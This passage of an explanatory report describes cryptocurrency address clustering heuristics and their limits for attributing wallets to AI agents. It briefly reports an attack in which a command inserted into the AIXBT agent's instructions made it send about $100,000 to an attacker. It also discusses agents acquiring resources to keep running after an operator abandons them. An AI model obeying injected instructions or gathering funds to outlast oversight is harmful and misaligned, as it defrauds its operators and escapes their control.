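# Address clustering heuristics for attributing cryptocurrency wallets to AI agents

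## Addresses, wallets and how AI agents use them

Address clustering is a set of methods for inferring, from public blockchain records, which cryptocurrency addresses have the same controller. An address is a public identifier that can receive funds, and its controller is whoever can move those funds. Researchers and investigators developed the methods on Bitcoin to trace the money of exchanges, gambling sites, drug markets and ransomware gangs. AI agents are a newer subject. They are programs, now mostly large language models with tools, that pursue a goal over many steps, and some of them hold and spend cryptocurrency. It is hard to measure how much they hold because the blockchain lists addresses without names, and one agent may use many addresses or share a single address with many other agents.

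### What the ledger records

A blockchain is a list of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies. *Cryptocurrency Network Analysis* (Tovanich, Coquidé and Cazabet, 2025) describes Bitcoin's blockchain as a distributed database that goes back to the system's first day, that nobody is in charge of, and that anyone can collect for free. Each entry includes amounts, a time and the addresses on either side, but no names.

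Each ordinary address has a private key and a public key. The private key is a very large secret number from which software computes the public key, and the address is the public key or a shortened form of it. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public key. To spend, the holder of the private key signs a transaction, and every computer on the network can check the signature against the public key without learning the private key. The network has no other test of ownership, so anyone who can produce the signature can move the money, whether that is a person, a company's server, a thief, or a language model with access to the file containing the private key.

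A program can open a cryptocurrency account and transfer funds without registering or identifying itself to anyone. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the features of cryptocurrency that bear directly on AI. Such accounts are usually called pseudonymous because their balances and transfers are public, but the identity of whoever controls them is not.

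New addresses are free. A program can create one offline by picking a random number and doing some arithmetic, and one secret "seed" can generate as many as needed. One controller with one backup phrase may therefore have thousands. (Strictly, a wallet is the software or device that keeps the keys, but people also use the word for a single address, and the literature on AI agents mostly does.) There are decent reasons to want many addresses. Bitcoin's white paper advised users against reusing addresses because reuse lets onlookers connect one payment with another. A shop may give each customer a separate address to see who has paid.

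An operator, the person or organisation that runs one or more AI agents, might give each agent its own address so that an agent that goes wrong can lose only its own budget. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines the operator in its payment data as an economic entity that may control many paying wallets and receiving addresses. If agents launch copies of themselves or act in teams, the group (an agent population) could spread its money over many addresses without any person planning it.

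### Bitcoin's outputs and Ethereum's balances

How much an outsider can learn about these scattered addresses depends on how the blockchain keeps its books, and there are two main designs.

Bitcoin records funds as unspent outputs rather than account balances. Each output is a sum that an earlier transaction assigned to an address. A new transaction spends one or more outputs in full and creates new ones. Suppose a controller has received 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 bitcoin at three different addresses and owes a supplier 1 bitcoin. Any two of these outputs would fall short, so the controller's software builds one transaction that spends all three, 1.2 bitcoin in total. The transaction creates an output of 1 bitcoin for the supplier and a change output of 0.199 bitcoin that returns to the controller, often at a new address. The remaining 0.001 bitcoin is the fee.

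That payment gives even an observer who has never heard of this controller grounds to suspect that four addresses belong together. Three appear together as inputs, each with a valid signature, and the fourth received what looks like the payer's change. Most classic clustering work starts from one of these two traces, because Bitcoin's raw address network reveals little about people. Tovanich and colleagues point out that most users have several addresses and use many of them only once, so researchers usually merge addresses into presumed users before they study anything else. A user's balance is then the sum of all the outputs that user can spend.

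Ethereum keeps a running balance for each account, much as a bank does. A payment of 1 ether from an account that contains 1.2 lowers the balance to about 0.2, and the rest stays at the same address, so the payment produces no change. Base, a cheaper network that the American exchange Coinbase built on top of Ethereum, works the same way, and Solana, a separate blockchain, works in essentially the same way. A controller with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 ether in three accounts would normally pay the supplier in three transactions, or first gather the money into one account. Either way, each transaction has one sender, so no record lists the three accounts as joint payers.

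Accounts are either externally owned accounts, controlled by a private key, or contract accounts, controlled by program code. These programs, called smart contracts, can also create tokens, which are currencies that exist as a table of balances inside a contract. The most important token for this report is USDC, which its issuer, Circle, keeps at a value of one dollar. When USDC moves, the contract logs the sender, the receiver and the amount.

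Tovanich and colleagues remark that the account design simplifies analysis because addresses need not be clustered first. This is true for an analyst who wants to follow individual accounts. But an analyst who wants to know the total wealth of a controller with forty accounts must still group them, as in Bitcoin, and lacks the best evidence that Bitcoin provides for doing so. Since AI agents mostly transact on Ethereum-type chains and Solana, most of the difficulty in grouping their addresses arises on account-based chains.

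### Who holds an agent's key

A language model cannot hold cryptocurrency by itself; it needs a tool that signs transactions. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) lists several software kits that supply one, including Coinbase's AgentKit. Some agents with wallets became minor celebrities. An agent called Terminal of Truths received a wallet containing a joke token and promoted the token until its value passed $1 million. Another agent, Luna, picked the winners of a social media campaign and paid them from its own wallet on Base, according to the *AI agents* page on Ethereum's website.

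Where the key is kept determines whether the agent owns this kind of money, in the sense that nobody else can take it.

In the crudest arrangement, the private key sits in a file that the agent's program can read, so the agent can sign anything at any time. Anyone else with a copy of the key can do the same, and the operator who generated it usually has one. Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*, a survey of agents on blockchains, that such agents often need access to their users' private keys. User and agent then share one address, and the ledger doesn't show which of them signed a payment.

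Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, considers a bare key a poor fit for autonomous software because whoever holds it has unlimited control. An attack on AIXBT, another popular agent, supports this view. Marino and Juels report that an attacker inserted a command into AIXBT's instructions, and the agent then sent the attacker about $100,000 in ether. Judging by their account, the attacker never needed the key but could still briefly move the funds, so a controller, as defined above, need not be a keyholder.

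In a second arrangement, a platform holds the key. Fireblocks, a custody company, lets an agent pay from a Fireblocks vault while Fireblocks keeps the private keys outside the customer's application. Coinbase lets buyers pay from one of its own wallets or from another signer of their choice. Depending on the product, the agent may only be able to request a signature, and a platform that holds the key can refuse, or freeze the wallet if the law requires it. Marino and Juels count custodial wallets among the few places where outsiders can still exert control over cryptocurrency. A platform that can sign alone is the controller of every wallet in its care, so even a correct clustering by controller could put ten thousand customers' agents into one cluster.

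The third arrangement is a smart-contract account. Its address belongs to a program, and the program decides which signatures it will accept for what. Gong lists the limits that an agent's wallet ought to support:

- caps on spending and on time
- restrictions to certain assets or to approved counterparties
- a threshold above which a human must approve
- a way to revoke the agent's authority at once

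A common device is the session key, a secondary key that works only for a set period or purpose. An operator might put $10,000 into a smart contract account and give the agent a session key that can spend $50 a day. An analyst could count the agent's funds as $10,000, as $50, or as nothing, since the operator can cancel the key at any time. The contract's code is public, so the analyst can see some of these limits. Gong expects subtler rules, such as a requirement that purchases fit the agent's mandate, to stay off the blockchain, so analysts won't see them.

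Some projects try to remove the operator altogether. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between the agent framework ElizaOS and the Oasis network that runs agents inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that are meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading or altering what happens inside. If an agent generated its key inside one and the seal held, the agent alone might control its money. People tend to imagine this arrangement when they hear "an AI with its own wallet", but it is probably the least common. An outsider cannot distinguish it from the others by looking at a balance, because a key in a file, at a platform or in a sealed processor can control the same kind of ordinary account.

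### How an x402 payment reaches the ledger

Much of what outsiders can see of agents' spending comes through x402, an open standard for paying for web requests. The name refers to status code 402, "Payment Required", which the designers of the web's HTTP protocol set aside and almost nobody used. Suppose an agent wants a weather forecast that costs one cent. Following the accounts that Coinbase and the standard's own documentation page, x402's *Facilitator*, give of the process, the payment goes like this:

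1. The agent's software requests the forecast from the seller's server.
2. The server answers with code 402, the price, the address to pay, and the tokens and networks it accepts.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to move one cent of USDC from its address to the seller's, and the software repeats the request with the signature attached. Nothing has reached the blockchain yet.
4. The server asks a facilitator, a service that checks and submits payments for sellers, whether the authorisation is in order. If it is, the server prepares the forecast.
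5. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain from an address of its own and pays the network fee.
6. Once the blockchain has confirmed the transfer, the server delivers the forecast.

As Base advertises, no human has to approve any step of the payment. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted 66 million x402 payments on 16 blockchains over 157 days, with a median of one cent.

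The address in step 5 is a relayer: it submits another party's signed payment and pays the fee. So each payment involves three addresses, and the way the ledger presents them is a trap. In an ordinary Ethereum transfer the sender of the transaction is also the payer. In an x402 payment on Base the sender is the relayer, who contributes no money except the fee. Ling and colleagues therefore take the payer from the log entry that the USDC contract writes when someone uses a signed authorisation, and check it against the source of the transfer itself. An analyst who skipped this step would credit one relayer with the purchases of all the agents it serves. The relayer is not a controller in any sense, since facilitators hold no customer funds; they can carry out what the payer has signed and nothing else. (Facilitators are optional, too. A seller may submit the authorisation directly, and then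 presumably one party is both relayer and recipient.)

A new Ethereum account normally can't send transactions until someone gives it a little ether for fees, and that first transfer links the account to whoever set it up. A wallet that only makes x402 payments needs no ether. Its USDC still has to come from somewhere, which leaves a trail, but one with less evidence for clustering.

On Solana, USDC produces no equivalent log entry, so Ling and colleagues have to identify x402 payments by a coarser sign, a known facilitator's signature as fee payer. The buyer must also sign to release the money. Two unrelated parties therefore routinely sign the same transaction, and applying the Bitcoin intuition that joint signatures indicate common control would wrongly group every buyer with the facilitator.

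An x402 payment also does not prove that an AI made it. The web exchange that makes a transfer an x402 payment happens off the blockchain, which records only a signed USDC transfer like any other. Coinbase markets the system for people unlocking an article and for ordinary back-end software, as well as for agents.

### The ERC-8004 registry

If payments do not identify agents, agents may be able to identify themselves through a standard called ERC-8004. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) first drafted it in August 2025, and it went live on Ethereum in January 2026. It sets up public registries where agents can have an identity, collect feedback from clients and obtain independent checks of their work. The identity registry is the most relevant to clustering.

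*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the deployed version of the standard. To register an agent, someone creates an identity token, a unique and transferable digital item with a serial number. The address that holds the token is the agent's owner. The token points to a registration file, usually stored off the blockchain, which lists the agent's name, its abilities and the web addresses of its services. A separate field gives the agent's payment wallet, which is initially the owner's address. To change the wallet, the owner must provide a signature that proves control of the new one. When the token is transferred, the registry clears the field so that payments don't keep going to the seller's address. An earlier draft of the standard, on Ethereum's own site, listed the wallet in the registration file and required no proof of control.

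The registry offers a rare public statement that a given address belongs to a given agent. The signature shows only that someone held the wallet's key on the day of the change, not that an AI uses the wallet or that the owner has no copy of the key. If the owner has never changed the field, the "agent's wallet" may be a person's everyday account. The registration file can also list the agent's identities on other blockchains, which would help trace one agent across networks, but nobody verifies those claims.

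Registered identities and wallets do not match one to one. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, sampled 746 registered identities that offered tools to other agents and looked up the wallet for each, using the owner's address where the wallet field was empty. They found 605 distinct addresses, so some addresses served more than one identity. Several agents may share a wallet, or one operator may have registered many times without setting the wallet field, and the count alone cannot distinguish these cases. Xiong and colleagues found that many registrations are placeholders with no working agent behind them.

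### From addresses to a figure for agents' wealth

Estimating from ledger data, for example, how many dollars AI agents hold takes two separate steps. Clustering groups addresses that supposedly share one controller. Attribution then labels a cluster with a name or a type, such as "exchange" or "AI agent". Clustering can succeed even when attribution fails. For example, an analyst may be quite sure that thirty addresses belong together without knowing whose they are.

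Attribution mostly relies on information from outside the blockchain. Tovanich and colleagues mention web pages that list the addresses of well-known businesses, posts on forums and social media, and statistical models that guess the type of an unknown cluster from its resemblance to known ones. One label is enough to name a whole cluster, including any addresses added to it by mistake. If an agent's developer posts one of the agent's addresses and a heuristic has tied it to 39 others, all 40 count as the agent's, along with everything in them. If the heuristic wrongly included the developer's savings, those would count too.

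The figure matters mainly because it bears on whether agents could keep themselves running. An AI system on rented servers stops when nobody pays the rent. Jin and colleagues hold that agents must be able to earn revenue and pay for what they use to be truly independent. Marino and Juels go further and argue that, because cryptocurrency converts so easily into goods and services, the ability to acquire it is nearly the same as the ability to acquire resources, which safety researchers treat as a dangerous capability and a component of self-replication. Tests for self-replication have therefore included setting up a Bitcoin wallet. An agent with $6,000 under its sole control and server costs of $20 a day could in principle run for 300 days after its operator abandoned it.

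An agent with money could in principle rent a new machine to run on, but it would also need a provider willing to sell to it and the competence to move its own software there. Gong takes a more modest view, in which the legal principal remains a human or an institution and the wallet holds a delegated budget. On that reading, a large total for agent wallets mainly shows that companies let their software spend more. The two readings disagree about who could take the money back, which a wallet's balance doesn't show. It helps somewhat to know whether the money came from customers as payment or from the operator as a top-up, but finding that out is also a clustering problem, because it requires knowing which addresses belong to the operator.

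### Counting the errors

The two possible errors in a clustering are false merges, which put addresses of different controllers in one cluster, and false splits, which put one controller's addresses in different clusters. Counting either requires ground truth, meaning addresses whose controller is known from a source other than the heuristic being tested.

Take six addresses. Three belong to controller A, two to B and one to C, so the true groups are {a1, a2, a3}, {b1, b2} and {c1}. A heuristic returns {a1, a2}, {a3, b1, b2} and {c1}. It has made what feels like one mistake, by putting a3 with the wrong group. The standard way to score it is to look at pairs of addresses. There are fifteen possible pairs, and these six are the ones to look at:

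| Pair | Same controller? | Joined by the heuristic? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2 | yes | yes | correct link |
| b1, b2 | yes | yes | correct link |
| a3, b1 | no | yes | false merge |
| a3, b2 | no | yes | false merge |
| a1, a3 | yes | no | false split |
| a2, a3 | yes | no | false split |

Pairwise precision is the share of joined pairs that belong together. The heuristic joined four pairs, two of them correctly, so precision is 2/4 = 0.5. Pairwise recall is the share of true pairs that the heuristic joined. It found two of the four true pairs, so recall is also 0.5, and a single misplaced address lowered both scores.

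Both rates are necessary because either is easy to maximize alone. A heuristic that put all six addresses into one cluster would have a recall of 1 but a precision of only 4/15. Plain accuracy, the share of all pairs on which the heuristic and the truth agree, is misleading because it also counts pairs rightly kept apart. The heuristic here scores 11/15, or 0.73, and nine of those 11 pairs are ones it rightly kept apart. A heuristic that joined no addresses would also score 11/15. On a real blockchain, where almost every pair of addresses is unrelated, it would score close to 100%.

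Scoring a heuristic by pairs of addresses gives large groups more weight, because a group of n addresses contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. An exchange with 1,000 addresses contributes 499,500 true pairs, while 1,000 agents with two addresses each contribute 1,000 in total. A heuristic scored on both together could miss every agent's pair and still have a recall above 0.99. Published accuracy figures come mostly from exchanges and other large services, so applying them to agents with a handful of addresses each is an extrapolation.

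## Linking addresses that are spent together

The common-input heuristic is the rule that one party controls all the addresses spent from in a single Bitcoin-style transaction. For the 1-bitcoin payment described above, it would link the three addresses that funded it but leave out the supplier's address and the change address. Lawyers mostly call the rule co-spend analysis, and computer scientists often call it the multi-input heuristic. Schnoering, Porthaux and Vazirgiannis (2024), in *Assessing the Efficacy of Heuristic-Based Address Clustering for Bitcoin*, trace it to Bitcoin's white paper, so the inventor knew about this privacy leak from the start. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *The Scroll*, the earliest academic study to use it mapped a network of presumed users and critically examined WikiLeaks' claim that it accepted anonymous donations. *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address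 Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) still describes it as the most prominent address clustering heuristic.

### How the rule builds clusters

At the start, every address is a cluster of its own. A program then reads the blockchain one transaction at a time and does the following:

1. It lists the distinct addresses among the transaction's inputs. If there is only one, it goes on to the next transaction.
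2. If there are two or more, it looks up the cluster that each one currently belongs to.
3. It merges those clusters, with all their members, into one.

The program ignores the outputs because receiving money is not evidence of common control. Spending requires a signature, but anyone can send money to any address without the recipient's consent.

Because step 3 merges whole clusters, it can link addresses that never appeared together. Suppose an agent has bitcoin at four addresses, A, B, C and D. It pays one bill from A and B together in March and another from B and C in April, then makes a small purchase from D alone in May.

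| Month | Inputs | What the program does | Clusters afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | makes each address its own cluster | {A}, {B}, {C}, {D} |
| March | A, B | merges the clusters of A and B | {A, B}, {C}, {D} |
| April | B, C | merges the cluster of B, which includes A, with that of C | {A, B, C}, {D} |
| May | D | nothing, since there is one input | {A, B, C}, {D} |

A and C were never spent together, but the rule links them through B. D belongs to the same agent, but the rule leaves it out of the cluster however many payments the agent makes from it alone. The four addresses form six true pairs. The rule found three of them and no false pairs, so its pairwise precision here is 1 and its recall is 0.5.

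Programs usually store the clusters in a structure called union-find. Each address has a pointer to an address in its own cluster, and exactly one address per cluster, the root, points to itself. To find an address's cluster, the program follows the pointers to the root. To merge two clusters, it points one root at the other, which moves all the members at once. In the example, B points to A after March. In April the program follows B to A, finds that C is its own root, and points C at A. To keep the paths short, the program attaches the smaller cluster to the larger one and, after each lookup, points the addresses it passed directly at the root. The time per lookup then hardly grows, even with hundreds of millions of addresses.

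The clusters are the connected components of a graph in which each address is a node and an edge joins any two addresses that are inputs to the same transaction. The order of the transactions therefore doesn't affect the final clusters. New transactions can only add edges, so the plain rule never splits a cluster, and a false merge is permanent unless the analyst intervenes.

The link from A to C depends on the agent having used B more than once. Bitcoin transactions spend each output in full, so B could contribute to both the March and the April payment only because it had received at least two separate sums. If every address received money only once, each would be an input to at most one transaction, and no cluster could grow beyond the inputs of a single payment.

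This largely explains the findings of *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (Harrigan and Fretter, 2016), which studied why the rule works so well. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (Fröwis, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2019) summarises the main drivers as address reuse and avoidable merging, meaning payments that combine addresses without needing to. If people had followed the white paper's advice against reuse, most of the chains would not exist. An agent that posts one Bitcoin address for tips or fees constantly reuses it.

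Neudecker and Hartenstein's *Could Network Information Facilitate Address Clustering in Bitcoin?* applied the rule to all Bitcoin transactions up to November 2016, about 173 million in total. One run took about half an hour on a server with 512 gigabytes of memory. It grouped 197 million addresses into 88 million clusters, an average of 2.24 addresses each. This average is a poor guide to the typical cluster because about 65 million clusters were single addresses that the rule had not linked to any other, while one cluster had 12 million addresses. Clusters that large form through chains of links, some of them false. Without the single addresses and the largest cluster, the average was about five addresses per cluster.

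### When the inputs have different owners

The rule that one party owns all of a transaction's inputs is an assumption based on how people usually behave. Bitcoin requires a valid signature for each input, but the network checks each signature separately and doesn't test whether the same party made them all. Schnoering and colleagues defend the assumption by comparing the effort involved. An owner of all the inputs can compute every signature alone, while several owners must agree on a transaction and collect signatures from one another. Most people paying a bill don't go to that trouble, so a single owner is the better guess.

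In a CoinJoin, several users pool their inputs in one transaction to make their payments harder to follow, and each signs only for their own money. The plain rule treats all the participants as one controller. Fröwis and colleagues point out that the algorithm also merges every cluster to which the participants' addresses already belonged. Joint transactions can also have purposes other than privacy. Two parties may both fund a payment channel on Lightning, a system for fast Bitcoin payments, and Bitcoin Magazine notes that this could cause a similar error.

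Analysts commonly respond by skipping any transaction that looks like a CoinJoin, and Schnoering and colleagues define a version of the heuristic with that condition. But recognising a CoinJoin is also guesswork, because the detection rules rely on the transaction's shape. A joint transaction that the filter misses still produces a false merge, and the analyst may lose a true link if the filter discards an ordinary payment.

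When an exchange that holds its customers' keys sweeps their deposits into one place, the rule links all the deposit addresses. This is correct in that the exchange controls them all, but it is a mistake to treat the cluster as one owner's wealth or to attribute a payment from it to a particular customer.

Mt. Gox, an early exchange that later collapsed, let users upload private keys and then swept the money from many users' addresses in large batches. According to Bitcoin Magazine, this produced a huge cluster on the public clustering site WalletExplorer, which called it MtGoxAndOthers and later renamed it CoinJoinMess. Mt. Gox could sign for those addresses when it swept them, but other people had controlled them earlier. The rule doesn't account for when control changed, so once the sweep joined the addresses, all their earlier transactions were attributed to the exchange too. The same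 would happen if an operator let an agent run with its own key for a year and then imported the key into a company wallet.

### Tests on wallets with known owners

The frequency of these failures is hard to estimate without ground truth, and almost none existed for most of Bitcoin's history. Schnoering and colleagues write that the choice of a heuristic "primarily relies on conviction".

Neudecker and Hartenstein checked clusters against internet traffic instead. They connected two monitoring computers to all the reachable machines in the Bitcoin network, recorded which machine passed on each transaction first, and tested whether a cluster's transactions tended to come from one internet address. A match would support the cluster with an unrelated kind of evidence. They could identify an origin for only about 10% of the transactions, and fewer than 8% of clusters had a conspicuous tie to a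 single internet address. This makes the method a weak check, and a correct cluster could easily fail it because internet addresses change and many people use wallet services.

Lightweight Bitcoin wallets, which don't store the whole blockchain, request the transactions that concern them from other computers, and a flaw in some wallets' requests revealed which addresses they held. Jonas Nick used this leak to collect the true contents of real consumer wallets and then ran the heuristics on them. According to Fröwis and colleagues, the common-input rule alone could link 69.34% of the addresses on average. This figure measures how much the rule finds, not how often it merges addresses wrongly. Of all the tests, this one is probably closest to an AI agent's situation because it covers small wallets with a single user, but applying it to agents still means extrapolating from people's wallets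 of more than ten years ago.

*How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering* (Müller, Elsner and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test. It scores the plain heuristic's clusters on nine established metrics, using address lists that cryptocurrency service providers supplied directly under European reporting law.

The rule performed worse on the full clusters than on the reported addresses alone. On the reported addresses, it never merged two of the reporting services, and it recovered pairs of addresses from the same service with a recall of 0.71. On the full clusters, which include addresses that no service reported, its precision was 0.36 and its recall was 0.44, and it failed almost completely for some services.

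It may seem odd that a rule can make no false merges on one score and have a precision of 0.36 on another. The first score counts an error only if the rule joins two addresses that are both on a list, and on the lists of different services. A handful of services own a small part of all Bitcoin addresses, so a false merge will usually pull in a stranger who isn't on any list, and the first score passes over it. In the simplest reading, a cluster with a precision of 0.36 contains 64 outside addresses for every 36 that belong to the service. (Some of the 64 might be the service's own, left off its list by mistake, in which case the rule is better than it looks.)

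The recall of 0.71 needs similar care, because Müller and colleagues found that one large service largely determined it by contributing many pairs. Pairwise recall also falls faster than the share of addresses found. If a single cluster captures a share s of a large service's addresses and the rest stay separate, the rule finds roughly s² of the pairs. A recall of 0.71 then corresponds to a cluster with about 84% of the addresses.

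*Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) tested commercial software from Chainalysis, the market leader, that clusters addresses and names the clusters. The researchers interviewed police investigators about how they use such tools, and from the interviews chose to compare the overlap in addresses, the flows of money, and the roles that addresses play. They then checked Chainalysis against ground truth from three services that police had seized, the mixing service BestMixer and the drug markets Hansa Market and Wall Street Market. Fewer than 0.5% of the results were false positives. Coverage ranged from 24.54% to 94.85%, which led them to call the product a reliable lower bound.

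| | Müller and colleagues | Lubbertsen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Method tested | the plain common-input rule | a commercial product with several heuristics and labels |
| Source of the truth | lists from European service providers | data from seized services |
| Kind of service | regulated providers | a mixer and two drug markets |
| Wrong inclusions | none between reporting services; precision 0.36 on full clusters | under 0.5% false positives |
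| Completeness | pair recall 0.71; recall 0.44 on full clusters | 24.54 to 94.85% |

Much of the gap in false positives probably comes from curation. A company that sells evidence to police has strong reasons to leave out doubtful links, and its staff can block a merge that looks wrong, whereas the plain rule accepts every link. Curation also reduces coverage, which fits the low end of the Chainalysis range, but coverage varies so much between seized services that each service's habits must matter too. Lubbertsen and colleagues stress that finding certain key addresses greatly increases coverage. They also saw coverage change over time and found the results hard to generalise when they added a second provider.

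The completeness figures are also on different scales. If the percentages are shares of addresses, and all of a service's labelled addresses count as one cluster, 24.54% coverage corresponds to a pair recall of about 0.06, and 94.85% to about 0.90. The plain rule's 0.71 is therefore not directly comparable with the range of 24.54% to 94.85%.

For AI agents, I would expect the plain rule's numbers to be the more relevant ones, if either set is.

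Companies curate clusters for the exchanges and criminal markets that their customers ask about, and are unlikely to give the same attention to a thousand small agents with a few addresses each. Neither study tested any agent's wallet, so applying their results to agents is an extrapolation.

### Addresses that the rule leaves apart

The common-input rule may link few addresses, as one case illustrates. In February 2022, days before Russia invaded Ukraine, someone sent hundreds of Bitcoin transactions with messages in Russian such as "GRU to SVR. Used for hacking!" The GRU and the SVR are Russian intelligence agencies. The transactions destroyed more than 7 bitcoin, worth about $300,000, by sending them to outputs that nobody can spend. In *Bitcoin Battle*, Oosthoek, Lubbertsen and Smaragdakis (2025) collected 986 addresses that were inputs or outputs in these transactions, labelled them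 by agency, and used a clustering service based on the common-input rule to look for addresses with the same owner.

Only 275 of the 986 addresses were inputs to the message transactions. The other 711 appeared there only as recipients, which the rule does not link. Applying the rule to those transactions alone would therefore produce at least 712 clusters, even if all 275 inputs were joined into one. Other transactions could link more of the addresses, since all 986 also sent and received small automated payments. Oosthoek and colleagues counted over 60,000 of these payments, but the rule links addresses only when a single payment spends from more than one of them.

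It is less clear how many of these splits are false. The labels, which name three agencies, rest largely on messages by an unknown author. Oosthoek and colleagues think an unauthorised party had obtained the private keys. If so, that party controlled the spending addresses on the day, whatever the agencies had done with them before, and others may have controlled the 711 recipients. Similarly, if AI agents' wallets pay one another constantly but never pool their funds, the rule would leave them in separate clusters, and an outsider would need other evidence to decide whether that was a mistake.

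### The Sterlingov ruling

American courts have accepted commercial clustering as evidence. In the leading case, prosecutors charged Roman Sterlingov with running Bitcoin Fog, a service that mixed customers' bitcoin to obscure its origin. Two government experts relied on Reactor, Chainalysis's tracing software. The defence called Reactor "junk science" and asked Judge Randolph Moss to exclude the experts' testimony under the Daubert test, which US federal judges use to decide whether an expert's methods are reliable enough to put before a jury.

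Moss refused in an opinion of February 29, 2024. He described co-spend as the most widely accepted clustering method and gave the usual reason for it, that a sender needs the private key for each sending address. He agreed with the defence that not all of Reactor's heuristics had been peer reviewed and that Chainalysis kept no central record of its error rate. Even so, he found substantial evidence that the software was "highly reliable" and, if anything, conservative. He added that a sceptic could check much of the work by hand using public blockchain data, though it would take many hours.

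In admitting the testimony, Moss had to decide only whether it was more likely than not the product of reliable methods, and he left the defence free to attack Reactor's accuracy before the jury. Clustering was also only part of the prosecution's case, which included materials found in Sterlingov's possession, forum posts and an analysis of internet addresses, according to Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024). The jury convicted him on March 12, 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the appeals court has since upheld the conviction and found the forensic evidence sufficiently reliable.

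Fortune (2024) reports that the defence's expert, Still, had called Chainalysis's attributions "unverifiable" and complained that no standards body oversees such companies. Mastercard then withdrew her testimony on the grounds that the data she had relied on was unverifiable.

Her complaint about standards is harder to dismiss than her data. Anyone can rerun the common-input rule, but Reactor also uses rules about how particular services behave, and those aren't public. In an earlier order, Moss let Sterlingov's lawyers see sensitive details of the heuristics but barred Sterlingov from reviewing them himself. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attorney-Eyes-Only Disclosure of Heuristics Used by Government in Analyzing Blockchain Transactions* reprints part of that order. *Problems with Heuristics in Crypto Tracing*, a guide for defence lawyers, objects that the filters for joint transactions are also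 proprietary, so outsiders can't tell how many such transactions get through.

Researchers have been more cautious than the court. Fröwis and colleagues warned in 2019 that wrong clusters could lead to missed or even false convictions. Müller and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, now argue that prosecutors and judges must consider how much the rule's reliability varies with the metric and the service. Their results don't contradict Moss, since he was ruling on a curated product and they tested the plain rule, but they make it risky to cite his opinion in support of any clustering that merely uses co-spend.

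A conservative tool is also better suited to a criminal trial than to estimating how much money AI agents hold. In a trial, a false merge could implicate an innocent person, while a false split mostly weakens the prosecution's case. An estimate made with the same tool would be too low, and because coverage could be anywhere from a quarter to nearly complete, nobody would know by how much.

### Agents that pool bitcoin

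The rule is most useful for an agent that earns small sums in Bitcoin and spends larger ones. Suppose an agent sells reports for 0.001 bitcoin each, gives every customer a new address, and owes 0.02 bitcoin for its servers. Twenty customer payments would cover the bill but not the transaction fee, so the agent needs 21. Spending them together links 21 addresses, which gives 210 correct pairs from one transaction. If an operator instead funds the agent with 1 bitcoin and the agent makes small purchases, it seldom needs a second input, so the rule links few addresses.

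Even in the favourable case, the rule is better at tracing what the agent earned than what it holds. The 21 addresses are empty after the payment. The agent's remaining funds are at addresses it hasn't spent from yet, including the one that received the change, and the rule can't link an address to others until the agent spends from it. Only reused addresses are likely to belong to a cluster and still hold funds.

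Groups of agents raise the problem of several signers again. If an operator holds the keys of thirty agents and sweeps their earnings in one transaction, the rule correctly attributes the addresses to one controller, but an analyst who counts clusters will count one agent instead of thirty. If the agents hold their own keys and sign a joint purchase, the rule wrongly merges thirty controllers into one. Schnoering and colleagues' argument from effort is weaker for agents than for people, because programs can exchange signatures in seconds. No study has measured how often agents do so.

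This method works only on Bitcoin and blockchains that track funds the same way, and AI agents transact mostly on other chains. An ordinary transfer on Ethereum or Base draws on one account, so the program would always stop at step 1 and leave every address in its own cluster.

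## Linking a payment to its change

A Bitcoin transaction spends its inputs in full, so wallet software normally adds a change output for the surplus. Otherwise, the surplus would go to the miner who adds the transaction to the blockchain.

Suppose an agent has 1.0 coin at address A and buys data for 0.3. Its wallet sends 0.3 to the seller's address, P, and 0.6999859 to a new address it creates, C, which leaves 0.0000141 for the fee. The ledger lists A as the input and P and C as outputs, but no field marks either output as change. The common-input heuristic can't link any addresses here because the transaction has only one input.

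If an analyst identifies C as the change address, the cluster grows from {A} to {A, C}, and the analyst correctly records the purchase as 0.3. The analyst also knows where the agent's remaining 0.7 is before the agent spends it. When the agent later makes a payment from C, the analyst can attribute that payment to the agent too.

Choosing P instead causes a false merge, because the agent's addresses are joined to the seller's cluster, and a false split, because C is left out of the agent's cluster. The analyst would also record that the agent spent 0.7 and had 0.3 left.

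*Concentration Within Distribution* (2025), a network study of Bitcoin, treats the smaller output as the change. Here that rule would mistake the seller's output for the change, and it would fail on most payments by an agent that pays small bills from one large deposit. Size is a better clue when there are several inputs. In the earlier example, a controller combined 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 bitcoin to pay 1 and got 0.199 back. Any one of those inputs would have covered a payment of 0.199, so the smaller output is probably the change, provided the software doesn't add unnecessary inputs.

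### Clues left by wallet software

*An Analysis of Anonymity in the Bitcoin System* (2011) pointed out that an analyst who knew which program had built a transaction could sometimes deduce which output was the change by reading the program's source code. Analysts usually don't know the program, so most later rules rely on guesses about how it builds transactions.

The oldest rules are based on whether an address has appeared before. If P has a history and C has none, C is probably the change. This assumes that the payer's wallet creates a new address for each change output, as many do, and that the payee reuses a receiving address, as a shop or a person who posts an address for tips may do for years. The rule gives no answer if both addresses are new, and the wrong answer if the payer reuses an old change address and the payee supplies a new one. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*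 (Möser and Narayanan, 2021) reports that the gambling site SatoshiDice sent the change from 5.77 million transactions to only 50 addresses.

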